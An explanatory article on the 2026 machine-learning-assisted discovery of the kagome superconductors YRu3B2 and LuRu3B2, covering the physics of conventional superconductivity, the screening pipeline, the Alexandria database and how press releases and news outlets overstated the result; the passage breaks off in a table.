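# Machine learning in the search for new superconductors: the SuperC result of 2026

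## What is a superconductor, and why is one hard to predict?

A superconductor is a material that conducts electricity with no resistance once it is cold enough. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in mercury in 1911, and superconducting coils now make the strong magnetic fields in hospital scanners and particle accelerators. Every superconductor that works at ordinary pressure needs deep cooling, which is expensive, so physicists and chemists keep looking for new ones. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2026) reports two of the latest, which are compounds of ruthenium and boron with yttrium or lutetium. Machine learning sped up the computer screening that led to them. Both superconduct only below 1 kelvin, within a degree of absolute zero, but they are interesting because a calculation came before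 the experiment, which is rare in this field.

A superconductor has no measurable electrical resistance. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (Hiroi, 2026) puts the upper limit on its resistivity at a billion-billionth of that of copper at room temperature. A superconductor also expels a weak magnetic field from its interior, which is called the Meissner effect. Experimenters want to see both properties, because a single superconducting thread between two contacts is enough to short-circuit a sample that is otherwise ordinary metal. The magnetic signal and the jump in heat capacity at the transition both depend on how much of the sample superconducts. The physicist Koichi Kitazawa called claims that rested on resistance and little else "Unidentified Superconducting Objects", whose initials spell the Japanese word for a lie. A confirmed superconductor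 is a material that someone has made and measured to superconduct throughout its volume, while a candidate is one that a calculation has proposed and nobody has yet tested.

The critical temperature, Tc, is the temperature below which a material superconducts. Physicists give it in kelvin (K), counted from absolute zero at −273 °C, so room temperature is a little under 300 K. Mercury has a Tc of 4.2 K, lead 7.2 K, niobium 9.2 K and magnesium diboride 39 K. In 1987 one of the cuprates, a family of layered copper oxides, passed the boiling point of liquid nitrogen (77 K) with a Tc of 92 K, and by 1993 the best cuprate had reached 135 K. In March 2026 Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues reported 151 K in a mercury-based cuprate that they had compressed and then returned to normal pressure (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*).

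### How electrons pair

In an ordinary metal, electrons collide with defects and vibrating atoms, and these collisions cause electrical resistance. In a superconductor, electrons move in pairs, even though their negative charges repel each other. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained this pairing in 1957 with what is now known as BCS theory.

An electron travelling through a lattice of positively charged ions pulls the nearby ions slightly towards its path. The ions are some ten thousand times heavier than the electron, so they respond slowly, and the electron has left by the time they have drawn together. They briefly form a patch of surplus positive charge, which attracts a second electron. Because the two electrons are never in the same place at the same time, this attraction through the lattice can outweigh their repulsion. In quantum terms, the first electron emits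 a phonon (a quantised vibration of the lattice) and the second absorbs it. Hiroi warns that this is a convenient picture of the attraction, not a sequence of events that really takes place.

The two electrons in a Cooper pair have opposite momentum and opposite spin. The rule that keeps individual electrons out of each other's states does not apply to pairs, and huge numbers of them share one state. Breaking a pair takes a minimum energy, called the superconducting gap, which is more than an ordinary defect can supply. Heat can break pairs, and the gap shrinks as the material warms, reaching zero at Tc.

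Comparisons between isotopes gave good evidence that atomic vibrations pair the electrons. Boeri (2019), in *Understanding Novel Superconductors with ab-initio Calculations*, recounts how Tc falls when a heavier isotope replaces a lighter one, which should make no difference unless the motion of the atoms matters. The contrast between lead and gold also supports this. Lead conducts worse than gold when warm because its vibrations scatter electrons strongly, but it superconducts when cooled, while gold stays an ordinary metal down to the lowest temperatures tried.

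A superconductor is called conventional if its electrons pair through phonons. The cuprates are not conventional, and after forty years there is no agreement on what pairs their electrons. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, counts three main schools of thought. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, had a language model score nearly 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity against nine proposed mechanisms. The 5,446 papers that supported at least one mechanism supported 1.8 on average. A model's reading of abstracts is a rough measure, but specialists describe the field in much the same way. As a result, methods for computing a critical temperature (Tc) from scratch work only for conventional superconductors, and a screening study that predicts a Tc has already assumed that phonons pair the electrons.

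### The quantities behind Tc

Electrons in a crystal fill the available states from the lowest energy upwards, two to a state, and the energy where the filling stops is the Fermi level. Only electrons close to this level can pair, because those further down have no empty states within reach of a phonon's energy. A high density of states at the Fermi level, meaning that the crystal has many states there, therefore favours pairing. One way to get a high density is a flat band, a set of states whose energy hardly changes with momentum, so that many of them fall within a narrow energy range.

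The strength of the interaction between electrons and vibrations is the electron-phonon coupling, written λ, a plain number without units. It sums up a more detailed quantity, the Eliashberg function α²F(ω), which gives the coupling separately for each vibration frequency ω. The relation between them is

λ = 2 ∫ [α²F(ω) / ω] dω

λ is twice the sum, over all frequencies, of the coupling at each frequency divided by that frequency. This division gives slow vibrations more weight than fast ones, so a soft lattice tends to have a large λ.

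The repulsion between electrons works against λ. The delay in the lattice's response weakens this repulsion, and the Coulomb parameter μ* represents what remains. Boeri gives 0.10 to 0.15 as the typical range for μ*. Theorists can compute μ* for a given material, but most studies pick a value in this range.

From these ingredients comes the standard estimate of Tc, which McMillan introduced in 1968 and Allen and Dynes refined in 1975:

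Tc = (ω_log / 1.2) exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

Here ω_log is a logarithmic average of the phonon frequencies, expressed in kelvin, with each frequency weighted by its share of λ. It sets the temperature scale, typically a few hundred kelvin, which the exponential then reduces, usually to a tenth or much less. The denominator is the attraction between two electrons minus their repulsion. The numerator contains the factor 1 + λ because the same coupling also makes the electrons effectively heavier. The numerical constants come from fitting, so the review *Electron-phonon interactions from first principles* (2016) calls the formula semi-empirical.

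What makes the formula treacherous is that the net pull sits in the denominator of an exponent. When λ is only a few times larger than μ*, a small change in either one changes the difference by a large fraction, and the exponential magnifies that again. With ω_log fixed at 300 K the formula gives:

| λ | Tc if μ* = 0.10 | Tc if μ* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 K | 0.004 K |
| 0.4 | 1.3 K | 0.27 K |
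| 0.5 | 3.6 K | 1.5 K |
| 0.6 | 6.9 K | 3.7 K |
| 0.8 | 14 K | 9.7 K |
| 1.0 | 21 K | 16 K |

In the middle column, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 nearly triples Tc, while the same proportional increase from 0.8 to 1.0 raises it by only half. The choice of μ* also matters more when λ is small. The two conventional values give Tc predictions that differ almost fivefold at λ = 0.4 but by only about a quarter at λ = 1.0. Computing λ to within ten per cent is a good result, but for a weakly coupled metal that error is the difference between a predicted Tc of 1.3 K and one of 2.1 K. Predictions are therefore least reliable, in relative terms, for superconductors with a low Tc, such as the two ruthenium borides. Xie, Quan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards high-throughput superconductor discovery via machine learning*, found that the formula also systematically underestimates Tc when λ is very large.

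Boeri explains that within any one class of materials, Tc rises to a maximum and then drops as the coupling gets stronger. The coupling that pairs the electrons also softens the lattice vibrations, lowering their frequency ω roughly as ω² = Ω₀²(1 − 2λ₀), where Ω₀ and λ₀ are the frequency and coupling before the softening. As λ₀ approaches one half, ω falls to zero and the lattice changes to another structure. This complicates computer screening, because the compounds with the most promising λ are often close to the point where their assumed crystal structure becomes unstable.

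### From a crystal structure to a number

The calculation starts from a list of atoms and their positions. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for solids, uses this list to calculate a total energy and a set of electron states. This is routine for a single crystal with a few atoms in its repeating unit. An extension, density functional perturbation theory (DFPT), then calculates the effect of shifting the atoms slightly along the pattern of a given vibration. It gives the frequency of that vibration and the change in the electric potential that the electrons move in. The change in potential gives the matrix elements, numbers that measure how strongly that phonon scatters an electron from one state into another.

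Most of the computation goes into adding these up. For every phonon, the sum runs over pairs of electron states, a starting one and a final one, that both lie at the Fermi level. In the space of electron momenta, the states at the Fermi level form a thin surface, and the computer samples that space on a grid of points. If the grid is coarse, most points miss the surface. In *Non-uniform grids to accelerate electron-phonon coupling calculations for superconductivity*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how erratic the part of the sum that counts allowed pairs can be for LaH10, a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen. It was very large on a grid of 15 points per side, zero at 16, at a peak again at 19, and zero again at 21. These values depended mostly on whether a grid point happened to land on the surface, rather than on the properties of LaH10.

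A dense grid fixes this, but it is slow to compute. For aluminium, one of the simplest metals, Wang and colleagues used a reference grid with 84 points per side. It required 204,680 matrix elements and 127 minutes of computing, and gave λ = 0.44 and a Tc of 1.2 K. By discarding in advance every pair with a member too far from the Fermi level, they cut the count to 2,538 and the time to three minutes, and got λ = 0.43. Such savings are recent. Xie and colleagues had earlier put a single α²F calculation at 100 to 1,000 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core), even for a pure element. At that rate, the 16,414 materials in SuperCon, the main database of measured superconductors, would take between 1.6 million and 16 million core-hours. Other parts of the calculation must be precise too. According to the review *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics*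 (2025), numerical errors in phonon calculations often have to be orders of magnitude smaller than those acceptable in ordinary DFT.

Screening projects therefore use coarser grids. *High-throughput superconducting Tc predictions through density of states rescaling* (2025) warns that a coarse first pass may discard an unusual material before anyone examines it properly. Bercx, Poncé and colleagues (2025) describe the largest careful attempt so far in *Charting the landscape of Bardeen–Cooper–Schrieffer superconductors in experimentally known compounds*. They ran coarse grids on 4,533 metals that chemists had already made and kept the best 949 for a full treatment. Calculations failed for technical reasons on 359 of those, and only 240 of the 949 made it through every stage.

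Boeri puts the best methods within 5 to 10 per cent of the measured Tc for most conventional superconductors. The results of Bercx and colleagues look much less accurate. Their most elaborate method gives 40.8 K for magnesium diboride, close to the measured 39 K, but it gives 21.2 K for niobium, more than twice the true value, and 34 K for ruthenium dioxide, in which experimenters have seen no superconductivity down to 0.3 K. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because these figures come from a list of the 30 known compounds with the highest computed values, and such a list tends to favour overestimates. Screening projects choose candidates for the laboratory in the same way, so anyone using their predictions has to allow for this bias. The calculations did much better at predicting whether a compound superconducts at all, and were right for 70 of the 76 top candidates that Bercx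 and colleagues could match to an experiment on the same structure.

### Two tests of stability

A computer can calculate a Tc for any arrangement of atoms, including ones that no chemist could make. Screening studies use two tests to exclude these.

The first compares energies. A compound can lower its energy by breaking up into a mixture of other compounds if that mixture has the same overall composition and a lower energy. Theorists plot the energies of all known phases against composition and join up the lowest ones to form a boundary called the convex hull. A phase on the hull has no lower-energy mixture to decay into and counts as stable at absolute zero. For any other phase, the energy above the hull is the difference, per atom, between its energy and that of the lowest-energy competing mixture. A larger difference means a stronger tendency to decompose.

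*Computational Investigation of Inverse-Heusler compounds for Spintronics Applications* (2017) points out that a phase above the hull may still form in the lab, because the computed energies contain errors and chemists work at temperatures far above absolute zero. Researchers commonly keep anything within 50 to 100 millielectronvolts per atom of the hull. *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (2026) traces that practice to the typical error of DFT formation energies, which is about 100 millielectronvolts per atom. Because the margin is about as wide as the error, a long list of "stable" compounds will contain many that are not stable.

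The second test checks the crystal's vibrations. When an atom in a stable crystal is pushed slightly out of place, forces drive it back and it oscillates. The square of its frequency is proportional to the restoring force. If the forces push the atom further away instead, that square is negative and the frequency is imaginary. An imaginary phonon frequency therefore means that the assumed structure is at an energy maximum and would change into a different one. It can also result from a technical fault in the calculation. *The Physical Significance of Imaginary Phonon Modes in Crystals* (Pallikara, Kayastha and colleagues, 2022) is a review that deals largely with how to tell these two cases apart.

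LaRu3Si2, a close relative of the two new superconductors, shows how a stability filter can reject a real superconductor. Its ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a flat network of corner-sharing triangles and hexagons, and it superconducts at about 7 K. In *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found imaginary frequencies when they assumed the most symmetric structure, and they say that a λ or Tc computed from it has no physical meaning. When they let the atoms relax, the crystal settled into a slightly distorted form, 13.7 millielectronvolts per atom lower in energy, with no imaginary frequencies. X-ray measurements had already found this form in the real material between 400 and 620 K. A filter that examined only the symmetric structure would have rejected LaRu3Si2. Bercx and colleagues rejected niobium nitride, which has a measured Tc of 16 K, because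 of imaginary frequencies. The real compound is stable because it is slightly short of nitrogen, which the idealised crystal is not. LuRu3B2 was also missed at first because it had weakly imaginary modes.

### Why theory was little help for so long

BCS theory explained superconductivity in 1957, but most of the superconductors found since then did not follow from it. Albu Mustaf and colleagues say that most discoveries since mercury have come by luck, and they count the cuprates, the iron-based compounds, the heavy-fermion and organic superconductors, the nickelates and magnesium diboride as accidental. Magnesium diboride is a conventional superconductor, so the theory covers it completely, yet nobody discovered its superconductivity until 2001. Bercx and colleagues estimate that researchers had found about a hundred conventional superconductors with simple, fixed compositions by the end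 of the twentieth century, roughly one a year.

Calling these discoveries accidental is perhaps a little unfair, because researchers had rules of thumb, traditionally credited to the American materials scientist Bernd Matthias. These favored materials with high symmetry and a high density of states, and ruled out oxygen, magnetism and insulators. The last rule in the usual list is "stay away from theorists". The cuprates broke several of these rules, since they are oxides and closely related to magnetic insulators. But theory had not been a reliable guide either. Two leading theorists had used it to argue that no conventional superconductor could exceed about 25 K. They based that limit on the materials of the day, and magnesium diboride, with its stiff boron bonds, exceeded it by a wide margin.

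BCS theory gives Tc once λ is known, but for decades nobody could compute λ accurately for a real compound. Theorists extracted it from experiments on known superconductors, so they couldn't use it to find new ones. DFPT made accurate calculations possible in the 1990s, but a prediction still needed a crystal structure to start from, and there was no dependable way to get one for a compound that nobody had made. The science editor John Maddox had called that inability a scandal in 1988.

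The main exception is the hydrides, hydrogen-rich compounds under very high pressure. In 1968 Neil Ashcroft argued that hydrogen, if squeezed until it became a metal, should superconduct at a high temperature, because its atoms are so light that they vibrate very fast. In 2014 theorists predicted high-temperature superconductivity in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, H3S, and a year later experimenters measured a Tc of 203 K at more than a million atmospheres. Hydrides have held the record for the highest Tc since. Their large λ probably helped, because at large λ a modest error in the coupling does not make the predicted Tc badly wrong.

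No such success followed at ordinary pressure. Hydrogen under a million atmospheres was one place researchers had good reason to look, but at ordinary pressure there are far too many possible compounds of three or four elements to run the coupling calculation on each. Albu Mustaf and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck, and they used machine learning to choose which compounds to run the calculation on.

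## What was announced in the summer of 2026?

Albu Mustaf and colleagues first made their result public on 16 December 2025 in a preprint, a paper that has not yet been through a journal's review, titled "Superconductivity in YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2". On 4 February 2026 they replaced it with a revised version whose title began "Machine Learning-Guided Discovery". The journal *Physical Review Research* published the paper on 17 June. Aalto University in Finland issued a press release on 29 June, and news sites in many countries ran the story over the next ten days or so.

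The paper has twelve authors, most of them at Aalto or at Rice University in Houston. Emilia Morosan led the work at Rice, where her team made and measured the samples. Päivi Törmä, a professor of quantum physics at Aalto, leads SuperC, the consortium behind the research. The newsletter writer thesynthesisai writes in *The Lattice* that Miguel Marques of Ruhr University Bochum developed the screening method. Andrei Bernevig is a theorist at Princeton who also holds a post in San Sebastián, Spain.

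### The SuperC consortium

SuperC's members want to find a material that superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure by 2033. Aalto usually gives 2023 as the founding year. The members first met that September in southern Finland, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *The SuperC consortium tries to find a material that is superconducting* (2025). When that article was published in February 2025, the consortium had 11 research teams. By September 2026, it had 14 group leaders and more than 80 researchers in four countries.

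Most of the known funding is private. In Aalto University's *Researchers aim to realize room-temperature superconductors starting with €2.7M in new funding*, Törmä explained that no suitable public funding existed for such an effort. The Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation gave 2 million euros, and the Keele Foundation gave 695,000 euros and later another 85,000. The Magnus Ehrnrooth Foundation and the Neste and Fortum Foundation also support the work.

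The Kavli Foundation, the Klaus Tschira Stiftung and the philanthropist Kevin Wells are providing a further grant for a project. Its main aim is to make and measure new compounds, according to Aalto University's *Professor Päivi Törmä and the SuperC consortium pursue room-temperature superconductivity*. Seven SuperC scientists also belong to a separate four-year collaboration on the theory of superconductivity, headed by Bernevig and funded by the Simons Foundation.

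The consortium grew out of an idea about flat bands. A single electron in a perfectly flat band should not be able to move, but pairs of electrons can carry a supercurrent there if the electrons' wavefunctions overlap in the right way. Törmä and her colleague Sebastiano Peotta worked this out in 2015 using quantum geometry, which describes how the wavefunctions change from one momentum to the next. Flat bands also favour pairing, so SuperC's members hope that the combination will allow much higher critical temperatures. Both new superconductors have a kagome lattice, which is a natural place to look for flat bands.

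### The claims in the press release

Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* makes a modest experimental claim. The team used machine learning to narrow down the possible combinations of elements, then ran detailed calculations on the promising ones. Morosan's group made two of the compounds and confirmed in tests that both superconduct. Aalto called this a proof of concept.

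Albu Mustaf and colleagues write in their abstract that the screening predicted both compounds, but in their introduction they describe only YRu3B2 as a confirmed prediction, because they had at first overlooked LuRu3B2.

*Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* (2025) had already provided a proof of this kind. It combined machine learning, quantum calculations and experiments, and reported two newly made compounds that superconduct.

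Aalto left the critical temperatures of the two new superconductors out of its press release. Readers learn that existing superconductors need cooling to near absolute zero, but not that the new ones do too. Both have lower critical temperatures than mercury. The release also has several passages about room-temperature superconductors and the energy they might save. Without the critical temperatures, a hurried reader could easily assume that the new materials work at room temperature.

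Törmä said in the release that researchers had recognised more than 7,000 superconductors over the decades, mostly by luck, and had been able to "theoretically predict the viability of about 20 of these". The figure of 7,000 depends heavily on what counts as a separate material, and the SuperCon database has more than twice as many entries. The figure of 20 is harder to check because the release includes neither a list of the materials nor a rule for what counts as a prediction. The contrast between the two figures is still a fair rough picture of the field.

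Most of the other claims are expectations. The best known is Aalto's headline claim of a process that "could yield thousands more". The text below the headline neither repeats that figure nor explains it. Two confirmed superconductors are not enough to support an estimate of thousands, at least not without data on how many predictions fail in the laboratory.

Törmä said only that machine learning "may" let researchers process billions of materials in the future. The search that led to YRu3B2 was far narrower, covering a single family of compounds with the formula RT3X2 and the same crystal structure as CeCo3B2. Aalto has also given different figures. Its exhibition page, *AI accelerates the search for a room-temperature superconductor*, describes choosing candidates from millions of possible materials. In a magazine article that September, the university said a trained algorithm could cover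 hundreds of millions of compounds. These figures may well describe different stages of the work, but they give very different impressions of what the method can do today.

In the release, Aalto also stated as fact that both materials "gain their superconductivity from electrons forming flat bands" in a kagome lattice. Albu Mustaf and colleagues are more guarded. They describe the relevant bands as quasi-flat and calculate that conventional effects outweigh those of quantum geometry.

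Törmä also said that "global energy consumption could be slashed" if a room-temperature superconductor, which nobody has yet found, replaced ordinary conductors in computers and data centres. Aalto's own figures imply a smaller saving. In its September article, the university put the possible saving at up to 25 per cent of the energy used by information and communication technology. It had earlier estimated that the sector produces 2 to 4 per cent of the world's carbon emissions. If emissions fall in step with energy use, this saving would cut world emissions by at most one per cent. That would still be a large amount of energy, and such a material would have other uses, such as in power lines and magnets.

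Aalto described SuperC as "the first coordinated global collaboration to find new superconductors". Schoklitsch (2026) reported in *In Search of the Room Temperature Superconductor* that another international team, which included Christoph Heil of Graz University of Technology, also called for a coordinated search for room-temperature superconductors in a strategy paper published in March 2026. By then SuperC had been running for more than two years.

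### How news sites retold it

Some of the coverage reported the hope of a room-temperature superconductor as a discovery. The worst case was a Taiwanese headline, TechNews' *人工幾十年只找到 20 種，AI 一出手就發現兩種室溫超導體新材料* (2026), which translates roughly as "In decades people found only 20; AI finds two new room-temperature superconductors at a stroke". Both halves are wrong. More than 7,000 superconductors are known, and the 20 were those that theory had predicted. Room temperature is about three hundred times the Tc of either new material. TechNews' own summary mentions only two new superconductors and describes room temperature as a possible later goal, so the mistake probably arose when someone shortened the story into a headline.

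The French site Techno-Science put the same idea as a question in *Grâce à l'IA, découverte de supraconducteurs à température ambiante ?* (2026), which it also published in English, German, Spanish and Portuguese. Further down, the article describes a room-temperature superconductor as still the ultimate goal. It has subtler errors as well. Törmä had said that machine learning may make it possible to process billions of materials, but the article describes a method that already does so. It also gives her "about 20" as the number of known superconductors for which anyone had done the calculations at all. That number is certainly too low, since Bercx and colleagues alone completed every stage of their calculations for 240 known metals.

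Other writers made similar changes to the tense. Antipov (2026), in *Раньше на поиск одного сверхпроводника уходили годы* on the Russian site SecurityLab, wrote in his headline that there is now a way to find superconductors by the thousand, where Aalto had written "could". 朱 and 徐 (2026), in *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体* ("Researchers discover two new superconductors with AI") for China's state news agency, Xinhua, replaced "machine learning" with "AI" throughout. They also reported that the work proved AI could be expected to extend screening to billions of materials. The team had raised this as a possibility but had not tested it.

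China's *Science and Technology Daily* covered the story better. Its report, *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料，为寻找室温超导体提供新路径* ("Machine learning picks out two new superconducting materials, offering a new path to room-temperature superconductors") by 张 (2026), followed the release closely but gave the release's date as the date of the paper. In an added comment, the newspaper's chief editor called AI an engine of discovery but warned that two new materials are a long way from a room-temperature superconductor. Researchers would still have to raise the critical temperature and find materials that are stable and practical to make.

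The editor also worried that if the existing databases are biased, an algorithm trained on them may pass over the most unusual structures, and its best candidates may be artifacts of the calculation. This is a reasonable concern for any method that learns from known materials, although the one miss the team has described, LuRu3B2, had a different cause. The news site ScienceNet reposted the story the same morning without the editor's comment, as 张's *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料* (2026).

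The most careful account came from a Polish technology site. Łysoń (2026), in *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* ("Should scientists be glad or afraid?"), drew on the paper as well as the release and gave both critical temperatures, with conversions to degrees Celsius. He wrote that the algorithm had not found a superconductor that works on a desk at room temperature. He saw the advance as a better way of narrowing the search. He worried most that people who use AI badly will produce false certainties faster than laboratories can refute them.

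Łysoń, 张, the two Xinhua reporters and the Techno-Science writer quoted no physicists from outside the collaboration. An independent specialist would probably have brought up the critical temperatures immediately.

### News since July

Aalto's autumn exhibition, Designs for a Cooler Planet, featured the two compounds. It ran from 1 September to 30 October and drew more than 15,000 visitors. The university also published a longer article, *How to search for a material that does not yet exist?*, in the September issue of its magazine. The article is more informative than the release. It includes the temperature, rounded to one kelvin, and the remark that this is "far from room temperature".

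Pertti Hakonen, who leads SuperC's experiments at Aalto, described separate work on graphite in the same article. Certain defects in the graphite crystal may allow superconductivity, and his group is trying to find out under what conditions and at what temperature this happens.

Kaja Hiorth, a doctoral researcher in Törmä's group and one of the paper's authors, develops machine-learning methods for the consortium. For now SuperC mainly uses machine learning to look for conventional superconductors. Hiorth and her colleagues would like to extend it to unconventional ones, which is harder because they cannot reliably calculate the examples an algorithm would learn from. They are starting with measurements on known superconductors that the standard theory cannot explain.

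The article also gives context for the "thousands" in June's headline, reporting that chemists had by then made two of the thousands of candidates that machine learning had proposed.

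## How were the candidates found, and what did machine learning do?

The search started from LaRu3Si2, a known superconductor whose Tc of up to 7.8 K is the highest reported for a kagome material at ordinary pressure. In March 2025, Deng, Jiang and colleagues published a theory of how it superconducts, and in the last appendix they described a screen of its chemical relatives. Seven of these researchers also co-wrote the 2026 paper on the two new compounds.

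### Why the team chose this family

LaRu3Si2 is a superconductor with a quasi-flat band near the Fermi level, and physicists disagreed about what pairs its electrons. *Nodeless kagome superconductivity in LaRu3Si2* (2021) reported that electron-phonon coupling alone could reproduce only a small fraction of the measured Tc, and suggested that the flat band might account for the rest. Deng and colleagues instead calculated that phonons do most of the pairing, and that the most important vibration is one in which ruthenium atoms move within their layer towards the centres of the hexagons. They argued that this vibration is slow in kagome crystals generally, so related compounds should share it, which also made the family suitable for a screen that assumes pairing by phonons.

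The screen grew out of a question about doping, which means changing the number of electrons in a crystal. In LaRu3Si2, the flat band produces a peak in the density of states about 150 millielectronvolts below the Fermi level. Removing electrons would lower the Fermi level towards that peak. Deng and colleagues calculated that removing about one electron per unit cell (the repeating unit of the crystal) would raise Tc by about half. Removing more than two would make the crystal unstable, and moving the Fermi level to the flat band would tend to make it magnetic. Chemists can change the number of electrons by swapping one element for another, so the team looked for swaps that would leave the crystal structure intact.

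A 1:3:2 compound has the formula RT3X2 and six atoms in its unit cell. The three T atoms form the kagome network, which is flat. These networks alternate with a second kind of flat layer, in which the X atoms form a honeycomb with an R atom at the centre of each hexagon. Because the three kinds of site differ, the same three elements can make up to six different compounds, depending on which element occupies which site.

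### From half a million combinations to 428 candidates

Deng and colleagues put every element up to bismuth (element 83) on the three sites in all possible combinations. They do not give the number of combinations, but if the three elements are all different, there are 83 × 82 × 81 = 551,286. The starting number may have been lower, because screening projects often leave out the noble gases, which hardly form compounds. Without those five elements, the total is about 456,000.

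The researchers kept a compound if it was metallic, nonmagnetic and no more than 100 millielectronvolts per atom above the convex hull. That left 3,063 compounds, between one in 150 and one in 180 of the starting number. For each, they ran the computationally intensive DFPT calculation, computed the Eliashberg function and estimated Tc from it with the McMillan formula. They set μ* to 0.10, the low end of the usual range, which gives the highest Tc estimates.

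The calculation was also the second test of stability. DFPT gives the vibrations directly at a limited set of wavelengths, and the computer interpolates between them. When Deng and colleagues found an imaginary frequency at one of the directly calculated wavelengths, they dropped the compound. When one appeared only in the interpolation, which can create false instabilities, they kept the compound and flagged it as possibly unstable. They acknowledged that compounds in both groups might settle into a less symmetric structure, as LaRu3Si2 does.

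| Stage of the screen | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Combinations of three different elements (estimate) | about 550,000 |
| Metallic, nonmagnetic and within 100 meV per atom of the hull | 3,063 |
| Predicted Tc above 1 K | 428 |
| Predicted Tc above 5 K | 58 |
| Predicted Tc above 1 K and within 30 meV per atom of the hull | 85 |

In their abstract, Deng and colleagues call all 3,063 compounds "stable", which uses the term loosely, since the number includes compounds well above the hull and predates the vibration test. A stricter limit of 30 millielectronvolts per atom leaves only 85 of the 428 predicted superconductors, about one in five. Aalto's magazine later wrote of thousands of candidates, presumably counting either other searches as well or all 3,063 compounds.

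The candidates fall into two types. In the first, a transition metal such as ruthenium, rhodium or iridium forms the kagome network, and the electron bands resemble those of LaRu3Si2. The highest predicted Tc of this type is 9.2 K, for TmIr3B2. The results on doping were disappointing. Most of these compounds have more electrons than LaRu3Si2, which moves the Fermi level away from the flat band, and most have a lower predicted Tc.

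In the second type, main-group elements such as beryllium, aluminium or bismuth form the network. These compounds have the highest predicted critical temperatures in the screen, up to 15 K, but they typically lie around 50 millielectronvolts per atom above the hull. Among those within 30 millielectronvolts, the highest prediction is 3.0 K. The compound predicted to reach 15 K is therefore one of the less stable ones and may be hard or impossible to make.

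YRu3B2 belongs to the first type. The screen predicted a λ of 0.74 and a Tc of 6.8 K, far above the Tc later measured in the laboratory, and put the compound exactly on the hull. Twelve compounds of the same type had a higher predicted Tc. Albu Mustaf and colleagues do not explain why they chose YRu3B2, but they may have wanted a stable, nonmagnetic and untested compound, and a search for one would have reached YRu3B2 quite early. Seven of the twelve contain cerium, praseodymium, neodymium, terbium, erbium or thulium, whose atoms often carry magnetic moments that tend to destroy superconductivity. Of the other five, only SrIr3Ni2 and LaIr3Ga2 are on the hull, and experimenters already knew that LaIr3Ga2 superconducts.

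Compounds of terbium and erbium passed a filter for nonmagnetic materials, probably because calculations of this kind often treat the electrons responsible for the magnetism as part of an inert core. Deng and colleagues mention experiments in which the ruthenium borides of thulium, erbium and dysprosium were magnetic. Some of the 428 candidates are therefore doubtful for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of λ.

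### The steps without machine learning

Albu Mustaf and colleagues describe this work as an "ML-accelerated high-throughput screening of the entire 1:3:2 kagome family", but the 2025 description of the screen does not indicate that an algorithm had learned to recognise superconductors and picked out YRu3B2. Deng and colleagues called their work "high-throughput ab initio calculations", meaning calculations from first principles, and they ran the full coupling calculation on all 3,063 compounds. They mention no learned model that predicted Tc or chose which compounds to calculate. Tiago Cerqueira, Antonio Sanna and Miguel Marques had trained such a model in 2023. Cerqueira and Marques also worked on the 1:3:2 screen, but with only 3,063 compounds left they had little need of the model.

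The earlier step narrowed about 550,000 combinations to 3,063. Finding out which compounds lie near the hull requires calculating their energies, and machine learning was probably used for this. The evidence comes from the database that the team used.

### The Alexandria database

Alexandria is an open collection of DFT calculations on crystals, which Marques and his collaborators have built up over about a decade. Deng and colleagues used it as the reference for the convex hull, and their tables list the candidates under Alexandria's identification numbers. The database held 115,535 potentially stable compounds in early 2024, according to *Developments and applications of the OPTIMADE API for materials discovery* (2024), and 193,416 by November 2026, according to Pires, Cavignac and Marques in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026). They also count about 15 million DFT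 calculations and about 145,000 calculations of electron-phonon coupling. The 3,063 coupling calculations of the kagome screen would make up about two per cent of the latter.

Most of the known compounds in such a database come from experiments, but the great majority of the entries are hypothetical. The simplest way to add new ones is to take a known crystal structure, fill its sites with every combination of elements and run DFT on each result. This wastes a lot of computing time because only about one combination in a thousand is stable. Machine-learning models reduce the waste by first predicting the energy above the hull, so that DFT is needed only for the promising cases. *Developments and applications of the OPTIMADE API for materials discovery* describes this as the main way Alexandria was made, with the rest coming from older searches that didn't use such models.

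The first problem was that a network normally needs the exact positions of the atoms, which come from the DFT calculation it is supposed to replace. Schmidt, Pettersson and colleagues (2021), in *Crystal graph attention networks for the prediction of stable materials*, solved this with a network that needs only the composition and the type of crystal structure. They trained it on more than two million DFT calculations and used it to search 15 million possible perovskites, a large family of crystals with a common structure. Deng and colleagues cite this paper as one of their two references for Alexandria.

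Schmidt, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Determination of the Global Zero-Temperature Phase Diagram of Materials*, show how the method works for a single family of compounds. Their network first predicted the energy above the hull for every combination of elements. They ran DFT on every compound with a predicted value below 200 millielectronvolts per atom, added the results to the training data and trained the network further on that family. They repeated this one to three times, until the average error was below 30 millielectronvolts per atom. They covered 20 families this way, eight of which had three elements and 571,704 possible combinations each. This took 397,438 DFT calculations in total, fewer than a complete scan of one of those eight families would have needed.

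Later versions of the procedure are more selective. In *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*, Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a chain of several models. A person or a generative model proposes a composition and a structure. A learned interatomic potential, which approximates the forces DFT would give, moves the atoms close to their resting positions. Another network estimates the energy above the hull, and the group discards every candidate above a cutoff, set between 25 and 200 millielectronvolts per atom. The remaining candidates go on to DFT, which is several orders of magnitude slower than any of the learned steps.

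Cavignac and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters. They started from more than 70 million structures made by chemical substitution, selected some in different ways and checked those with DFT.

| How the structures were selected | Checked with DFT | On the hull | Within 100 meV per atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 29,671 | 0.8% | 36.2% |
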